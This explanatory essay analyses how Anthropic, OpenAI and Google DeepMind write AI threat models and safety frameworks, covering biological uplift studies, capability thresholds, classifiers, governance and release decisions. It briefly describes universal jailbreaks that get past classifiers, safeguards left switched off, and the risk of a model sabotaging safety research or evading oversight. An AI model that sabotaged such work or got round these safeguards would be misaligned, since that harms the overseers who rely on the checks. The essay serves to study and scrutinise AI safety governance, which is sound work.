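# AI risk threat models and the decisions that follow them

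## What is an AI threat model, and which decisions is it meant to change?

An AI threat model describes how an AI system could contribute to a severe harm, including who acts, what they use the system for, and which steps lead from that use to the harm. The term comes from computer security, where engineers work out how an attacker might get into a system before they decide what to defend. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now write threat models for biological attacks, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. They use these threat models in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the precautions the company will take.

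In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts. Most of this activity is voluntary. Publishing a framework also costs a company far less than holding back a product, so the number of frameworks is weak evidence that they change anyone's decisions.

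### A novice and a biological weapon

One commonly discussed threat model concerns a person without specialist training who wants to kill large numbers of people and asks an AI model for advice. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes this person as having a college education, no relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and very few of those want to. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser, lack of knowledge would no longer stop anyone with access to it.

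Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the same scenario under set headings. AI's role is to raise novices to the level of experts. Anthropic illustrates the possible scale of harm with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost. It is less sure about likelihood, since terrorists have rarely used such weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. Even so, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO (2026) reported that this included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons.

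A threat model fails if it misidentifies what prevents harm. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill would still stop most novices. If they are right, good advice adds less danger than the threat model implies.

The story also does not specify when a company should act. That requires a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which the company will do something more. Carnegie Endowment suggests a threshold at which the model's advice could give the novice, for instance, a better than 10 percent chance of success. The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives no number. Its threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. An if-then commitment is a promise based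 on a threshold ("if a model can do X, we will do Y first").

Companies set the limit on ability, even though the worry is about harm, because ability is easier to measure. Other industries limit harm directly. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies define limits of that kind too, but advises against relying on them yet because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, concedes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that abilities are only an indirect proxy for harm, since they leave out how people will actually use the system. A company can therefore set a threshold at the wrong level. It can also word a threshold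 so loosely that nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

The next step is the evaluation, a test or study of what the model can do. The ideal evaluation would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Nobody can run that study, so Anthropic instead gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but not Claude, Anthropic's family of models, while others used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans.

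| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards, and Opus 4, the more capable of the two models, scored below it. Every participant in its group also made errors that would have made the plan fail. But the group's score has a wide margin of error, 13 points either way. If the internet group's 25 percent is exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so it could be above the threshold. An evaluation like this can fail because writing a plan differs from carrying it out, or because the testers did not get the model's best work out of it.

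A threshold finding is the company's stated conclusion from the results that a model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or cannot be shown not to have reached it. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience had also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They saw substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would still stop many attackers. Anthropic concluded that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, but that it could rule out that need for Sonnet 4. The weakness is that the company judging the evidence has a product to sell. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

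Because of this finding, Anthropic needed safeguards to lower the risk. Its set for this case is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which includes classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and limits on who may use the model without them. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the classifiers across many questions. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief with a copy could undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

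Safeguards can fail because they aren't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

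The last step is the decision. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its abilities were well short of the thresholds, or if it had crossed one but the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them, and later described the first choice as precautionary. This step fails when decision-makers know the finding but don't change their plans. Koessler and colleagues hope that setting limits in advance would prevent this.

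### Which decisions are at stake

Outsiders mostly see decisions about public release, which usually involve more than whether to release a model. A company can also give some users fewer restrictions than others. For example, Anthropic allows one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biology classifiers, because those users have legitimate reasons to ask questions the classifiers block.

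Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, matters more for other threat models than for the novice one. Anthropic also worries about sabotage, because a model that writes much of a company's code could tamper with safety research or with the training of its successors. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 on its own systems before releasing it, so a rule that applies only at public release would come too late for that danger. The novice threat model is still relevant to internal use because of the 50,000 contractors.

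Further training is a separate choice. Koessler and colleagues count starting a large training run among the few decisions that could create much of the risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of Anthropic's policy promised to pause development as well as release if adequate safeguards were not ready. A company must also decide whether to keep a model it cannot secure, and in the Carnegie Endowment example it should not.

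Threat models can also guide research and hiring long before any model reaches a threshold. A company that expects its models to reach one in two years can plan for the people and methods it will need. Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" for this reason. Governments can use the same analyses. GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to company frameworks. A government worried about a novice using AI advice to build a biological weapon might also restrict the sale of synthetic DNA instead of regulating AI, which could prevent the novice from building the weapon however good the advice was.

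### What it takes to say that an analysis changed a decision

Anthropic could estimate how much Claude improved participants' plans because some participants worked without it. The claim that an analysis changed a decision also depends on a comparison, since it means the company would have done something else without the analysis. But decisions rarely have a control group, so this claim is harder to test.

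The fact that a company follows its framework does not show that the framework changed any of its decisions. For example, a framework might require filters on biology questions that the company would have installed anyway to avoid embarrassing headlines.

Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under the same policy and reported on both in the same system card, the document on capabilities and safety that a company publishes with a model. The findings differed, and so did the safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that the findings determined which safeguards each model got, though Anthropic might have given its strongest model extra protection anyway. It is much weaker evidence that the findings affected the decision to release, since Anthropic released both models.

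Early preparation can also hide the effect of a threat analysis. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first used them. A company that prepares early can release on schedule, so its release looks the same from outside as that of a company that ignored the analysis. Telling the two apart requires knowing what staff had planned before the finding and what they changed afterwards. Visible sacrifices, such as delaying a release or turning away a group of customers, are the easiest evidence to interpret.

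### Followed, read narrowly, amended or ignored

When a company's own rule requires a sacrifice, four things can happen. Anthropic's history has known examples of all four, partly because the company keeps a public log where it records policy changes and admits lapses, which are harder to find at companies that disclose less.

- **Followed.** The company does what the rule requires, as with Opus 4 and ASL-3.
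- **Read narrowly.** The wording allows two readings and the company takes the less demanding one. Before October 2024 Anthropic replaced the tests of autonomy named in its policy without amending the policy. It acknowledged that the text could be read as requiring an amendment, and argued that the new tests were better.
- **Amended.** The company changes the rule. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic edited a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders.
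- **Ignored.** The rule stands and the company does not do what it requires. Anthropic reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late and leaving standard techniques out of others. "Ignored" covers oversights as well as deliberate breaches, and it matters which one happened.

Amendments are the hardest to judge, because the company complies with whatever text it adopts. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat. The Next Web reported that by August, Anthropic was saying its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that possible uplift might have been enough to meet the threshold. Amending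 a threshold is routine when every model is far from it, but this amendment may have changed whether existing models met it.

### Why a departure can be right

Sometimes the analysis is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that uplift studies before Anthropic's found little or no effect from AI help, and experts still disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. An analysis can also be too reassuring. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion, so deferring to Anthropic's analysis would have meant relying on a weak argument.

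Analyses also become outdated quickly. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that many tests then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A company that keeps using an obsolete test because its policy names it may be less safe as a result.

The benefits of an ability may also outweigh the harm. Knowledge that would help an attacker grow a virus also helps people who develop vaccines. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have tended to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. For now, they recommend that limits on risk inform decisions but not settle them.

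The most contested reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence, so it no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what rivals do. This argument holds only if rivals would continue and the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. Both conditions are hard to check, and Anthropic profits from believing them. Koessler and colleagues favour setting limits beforehand because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once it has arrived. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, when it already had several models under ASL-3, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The timing does not refute the argument, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence about what rivals would do.

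## What do companies' safety frameworks oblige them to do?

Companies' safety frameworks differ in what they require when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows release only after the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards and publish its reasoning about the risk. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

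### Which abilities trigger the rules

OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it as easily with the tools of 2021.

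Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help. In AI research, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate the research, which OpenAI would recognise if models improved by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

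Anthropic's safety framework has four thresholds. The first two cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would not consider this threshold crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it by the same amount.

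Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model's ability to break into power grids would trigger OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind's framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against both levels for weapons.

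Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give early warning. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If they decide the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they can respond just by moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but it means an alert doesn't commit the company to any new safeguard.

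Smaller developers and later entrants have adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and xAI among twelve companies with published policies, and identifies thresholds that require new safeguards as a common element. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which abilities to track.

### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

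OpenAI promises not to release a High model until the company itself judges that its safeguards are sufficient. For each release, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard must perform. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then assesses whether the safeguards together are enough.

OpenAI does give examples of possible safeguards. To stop a would-be terrorist, it could train the model to refuse, monitor users and ban offenders, or restrict access to people it trusts. It could test these measures by paying outsiders to break them. However, OpenAI describes the list as illustrative and warns against reading it as a checklist. If expert testers got past the safeguards after 200 hours of work, OpenAI could call that a pass or a fail without breaking its framework, because staff set the passing mark separately for each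 release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the framework as setting stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. A critic disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling the High standard "super vague" and finding it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The critic has the better case on this point, because OpenAI usefully says which evidence it will consider but not how much of it would be enough.

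Google DeepMind's equivalent phrase is "an acceptable level". The company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable by considering how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar harms have happened. It adds that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Even someone who knew all the test results could not work out the decision from these criteria.

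Its security rules seem more specific, but they allow exceptions. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups to the second level of a scale that the research organisation RAND developed for protecting AI models from theft. The company may still go ahead without reaching the recommended level if it "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

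Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations separately in a table. For known biological weapons, the two are close. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, and it expects these to meet its recommendation, though it doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it plans to apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of request. It recommends going further, with protection that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to break reliably, probably including security at around RAND's fourth level.

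The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that no user, including one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also wants controls that would stop a company's chief executive from getting around the company's usage rules. Anthropic's plans for itself include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays do. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

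Many of these plans are targets in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade itself on them and to "strive to avoid" weakening goals just because it cannot meet them. In April 2026, it announced that it had launched the security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The goals can therefore lead to work, though launching a project is one of the easier things to achieve.

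The firmest new duty in Anthropic's policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk and, if so, why. Anthropic must keep to the safeguards as the report describes them or disclose noteworthy departures. The company could therefore report that a model poses a high risk, publish an argument that the benefits are greater, and release the model without breaking the policy.

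A framework can specify the result a safeguard must achieve without prescribing the method, for example by stating how much expert effort the safeguard must withstand. Companies do have a reasonable defence for loose wording about methods. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and Google DeepMind points out that it cannot always know in advance which safeguards a more capable model will need.

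Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and found that vague commitments made the companies' decisions hard to predict. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would score 52 percent. These scores depend on how the criteria are weighted, and they measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. They also predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks. Even so, most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already put in writing.

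### Training and internal use

A model can do damage before its release if it leaks, if staff misuse it, or if it acts against its developers' intentions (misalignment). The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks treat the stages before release differently from release itself.

| Threshold reached | Further development | Internal use | Public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Security controls | Security controls | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
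| OpenAI: High, cyber | Security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if use is large-scale | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: critical level, misuse | Security | Security | Security and safeguards against misuse |
| Google DeepMind: critical level, AI research | Security | Security, plus other safeguards if use is high-risk | Security and other safeguards |

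In the table, only OpenAI's Critical threshold explicitly requires a company to stop developing a model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security measures would be adequate for a Critical model. It must also put safeguards in place before it resumes, because another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI applies the same "sufficiently minimize" test to High models, and in 2025 it did not say what a Critical standard would contain.

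OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* designated the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. OpenAI had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring training and deployment together.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has been writing training rules outside the framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety documentation. The company believes it should require this documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model, and was still working on a framework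 to codify the guidelines. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including isolated environments that contain models during research. These practices may protect people better than the 2025 text does, but a company can drop practices more quietly than written commitments.

Google DeepMind's exemption for internal use makes sense for misuse by outsiders, since someone seeking a weapon cannot query a model that only Google staff can reach. The exemption is less reassuring where an employee is the threat, or where many contractors have access, as at Anthropic. Another limit is that Google DeepMind ties its full assessment to a new model's first external release, and carries out earlier checks "as appropriate". It may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted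 testers.

Anthropic doesn't divide its duties by stage in this way. Its Risk Reports must cover an internal model if the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model it uses internally poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders learn about the danger. The policy requires Anthropic to stop training at a threshold only in the competitive situations described below.

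### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little independent power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and can renew members' one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI explains by saying that the group cannot "filibuster". Without this rule, the group could block a release indefinitely by not meeting, even though it has no formal veto. But the rule also lets leadership go ahead before the group has finished its work.

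OpenAI could also overrule the panel without outsiders knowing. It promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model and the decisive evidence, but not the panel's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of it. Outsiders would also need to see that recommendation to tell whether a threat analysis had changed a decision.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, jointly approve each Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust need to give explicit approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

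Anthropic has added some checks by staff and outside reviewers. At least 200 employees must see each report without redactions, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The trust can demand an external review. Anthropic must also obtain one if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

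Google DeepMind must have an internal governance body approve a safety case before it can deploy a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The companies also differ in who can change the framework. Anthropic's board must approve any amendment, after consulting the trust. OpenAI uses the same process for amendments as for releases, so the executive bound by the framework also has the final say on its wording, unless the board steps in.

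### What the companies may do if rivals are less careful

OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

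The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, then blocking the same help at OpenAI prevents little harm. This can be true for one company and still lead to a bad result when a whole industry acts on it. If five companies each release an unprotected model because the other four have done so, each adds little to the danger, but the danger stays high and none of them has a reason to reduce it. The duty to stay more protective slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because each time a rival loosened its safeguards, OpenAI could loosen its own and still be more protective than the rival.

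The public announcement is probably the most valuable condition, since it would let others challenge what OpenAI says about its rival. But OpenAI can take rivals into account without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind also makes this comparison as part of its ordinary judgement, and reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few safeguards.

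Anthropic's commitments work the other way round, in that they require more of the company when its rivals are behind or are behaving well. Two of them could delay a model that has reached the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
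- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.

Many situations fit neither of these two cases. For example, if Anthropic and two rivals all had models that could automate research, and only one rival was careful, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and not all its competitors would be careful. This seems at least as likely as either situation on the list. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice with the company.

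Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under a third, less demanding commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model to do this.

### Why the legal duties are in separate documents

Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California and the European Union now require developers to document how they manage severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded with a second document. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk, and not to grow "to address every obligation we face". Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal requirements instead.

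Part of the reason is that companies and the law define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses the term for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, while the law sets a much lower bar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has a threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, so a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet only the legal document's threshold.

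The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, also covers more subjects than the Preparedness Framework, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. In 2025 OpenAI left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and listed the ability to undermine safeguards only as a topic for research. OpenAI calls most of its work on manipulation and loss of control exploratory, however, and has not yet described distinct levels of ability for manipulation.

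The document OpenAI uses to show it complies with the law repeats much of the wording on weapons and cyberattacks from its voluntary framework. Its second tier for biological weapons is essentially the voluntary framework's High threshold, and its third is the Critical threshold. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without extra measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", a vague phrase that also comes from the voluntary framework.

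OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves out parts of its Preparedness Framework. It has no competitor clause, which makes it stricter on that point. But it also lacks the instruction to halt development at Critical, and it covers internal use only in some cases involving the risk of models getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, but designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under California's law.

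OpenAI also oversees the two documents differently. Its legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It must reassess the document at least once a year and, under the European code, draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow it. For Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks. OpenAI also promises to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but that document sets no deadline for explaining changes. Only the Preparedness Framework contains the promise to halt development at Critical, so OpenAI could weaken that promise without having to explain the change within 30 days.

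## How often has reaching a threshold changed a release?

When a model has reached a threshold, AI companies have usually added safeguards and released it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published at least 13 notable threshold findings between May 2025 and December 2026, and six of them came with new safeguards. Alongside one finding, Anthropic decided to keep the model from the general public, but for reasons outside its safety framework. None of the companies announced at launch that a finding had delayed a model.

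### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

The earliest clear case is Claude Opus 4, though work on its safeguards started with an older model. In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its weapons threshold to need only baseline safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it expected the early versions to need fixing.

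Opus 4 was that next model, and it did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. When Opus 4 launched in May 2025, Anthropic was still evaluating it and said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if later tests showed the model didn't need them. Until then, Anthropic had little choice under its policy but to keep them, because it could not show that Opus 4 was well short of the threshold.

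Anthropic used the threat model to decide what its safeguards should block. Biosecurity experts told the company that making a weapon takes a long time and has many steps that tend to fail, so a novice would need help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks and did not try to stop a user from learning a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

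The classifiers were the main safeguard, and Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Slower programs checked conversations afterwards, so they could detect a jailbreak but not stop it. If it found a jailbreak, Anthropic planned to generate many variations of it, retrain the classifiers on them and close the gap within days or weeks. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before launch, and Anthropic says it fixed the weaknesses they revealed.

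Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One required two people to approve access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which would give security staff longer to notice. The controls were mainly meant to stop criminal groups and other attackers without state backing. Anthropic left better protection against sophisticated insiders for later, which fits the exception for such insiders it had added to its policy that month. On the day the news of the activation broke, a critic published a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

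The finding on Opus 4 probably caused less of this than it seems. Anthropic had decided after Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would get the safeguards unless tests clearly showed that it didn't need them. Because this plan covered only the most advanced model, the contrast with Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence of the finding's effect than it first looks.

There is better evidence that the policy itself mattered. Because of it, staff knew which threshold was coming and what they would have to build. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and had done so at reasonable cost. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that its policy worked, but in the same post it conceded that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected and had done little to build agreement about the risks. If its account is right, the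 policy changed how Anthropic protected Opus 4, but nothing suggests that it changed whether or when Anthropic released the model.

### Threshold findings from May 2025 to December 2026

In the table, "known weapons" and "novel weapons" are Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Model | Date | Threshold | Finding | What changed | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
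| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Known weapons | Not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards | Same month |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Known weapons | Ruled out | Nothing | Same month |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By June 2025 | Early warning, cyber | Warning level reached, critical level not reached | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | Already public |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology | Not ruled out | Safeguards for High | Same month |
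| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Early warning, biology | Critical level not ruled out | Stronger safeguards | Same month |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cyber | Not ruled out | Safeguards for High | Same month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Known and novel weapons | Known: treated as reached. Novel: not reached | No general release, because of its cyber abilities | Selected partners only |
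| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Known and novel weapons | Same, but "much less clear" on novel weapons | New classifiers on Fable, limited access to Mythos | Fable to everyone, Mythos to vetted partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before September 2026 | Critical, cyber | Not reached | Nothing under the Critical rules | Before Astra |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Known and novel weapons | Known: treated as reached. Novel: not reached | Nothing new | Fable to everyone, Mythos to vetted partners |
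| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical, cyber | Reached | Stronger safeguards, inside and outside the company | Same month, to the public |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Known and novel weapons | Known: treated as reached. Novel: not reached | Same biology safeguards as Fable | Same month |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Novel weapons | Not reached | Nothing new | Fable to everyone, Mythos by application |

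The outcomes add up as follows:

- **Safeguards added:** six (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-5.3-Codex, Fable 5 and Astra).
- **Access narrowed:** one (Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so this case is also among the six).
- **Release or training delayed:** none that a company announced at launch, although preparing Astra's safeguards may have taken time.
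- **Withheld from the public:** one (Mythos Preview).
- **No new safeguard or limit:** six (Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2).

In none of the six "no change" cases is a company known to have found that a model had reached a threshold and then done nothing. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4. OpenAI's description of Astra as its first Critical model implies that Sol was below that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning, which commits Google DeepMind only to an assessment and a plan. The other three models got safeguards that Anthropic had already built for Fable 5.

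The table leaves out many models that companies treated the same way as their predecessors. For example, OpenAI has applied its High safeguards for biology across the GPT-5 series, and Anthropic has used its ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models. Including these models would make "no change" by far the most common outcome, but only because companies had already made the change for earlier models.

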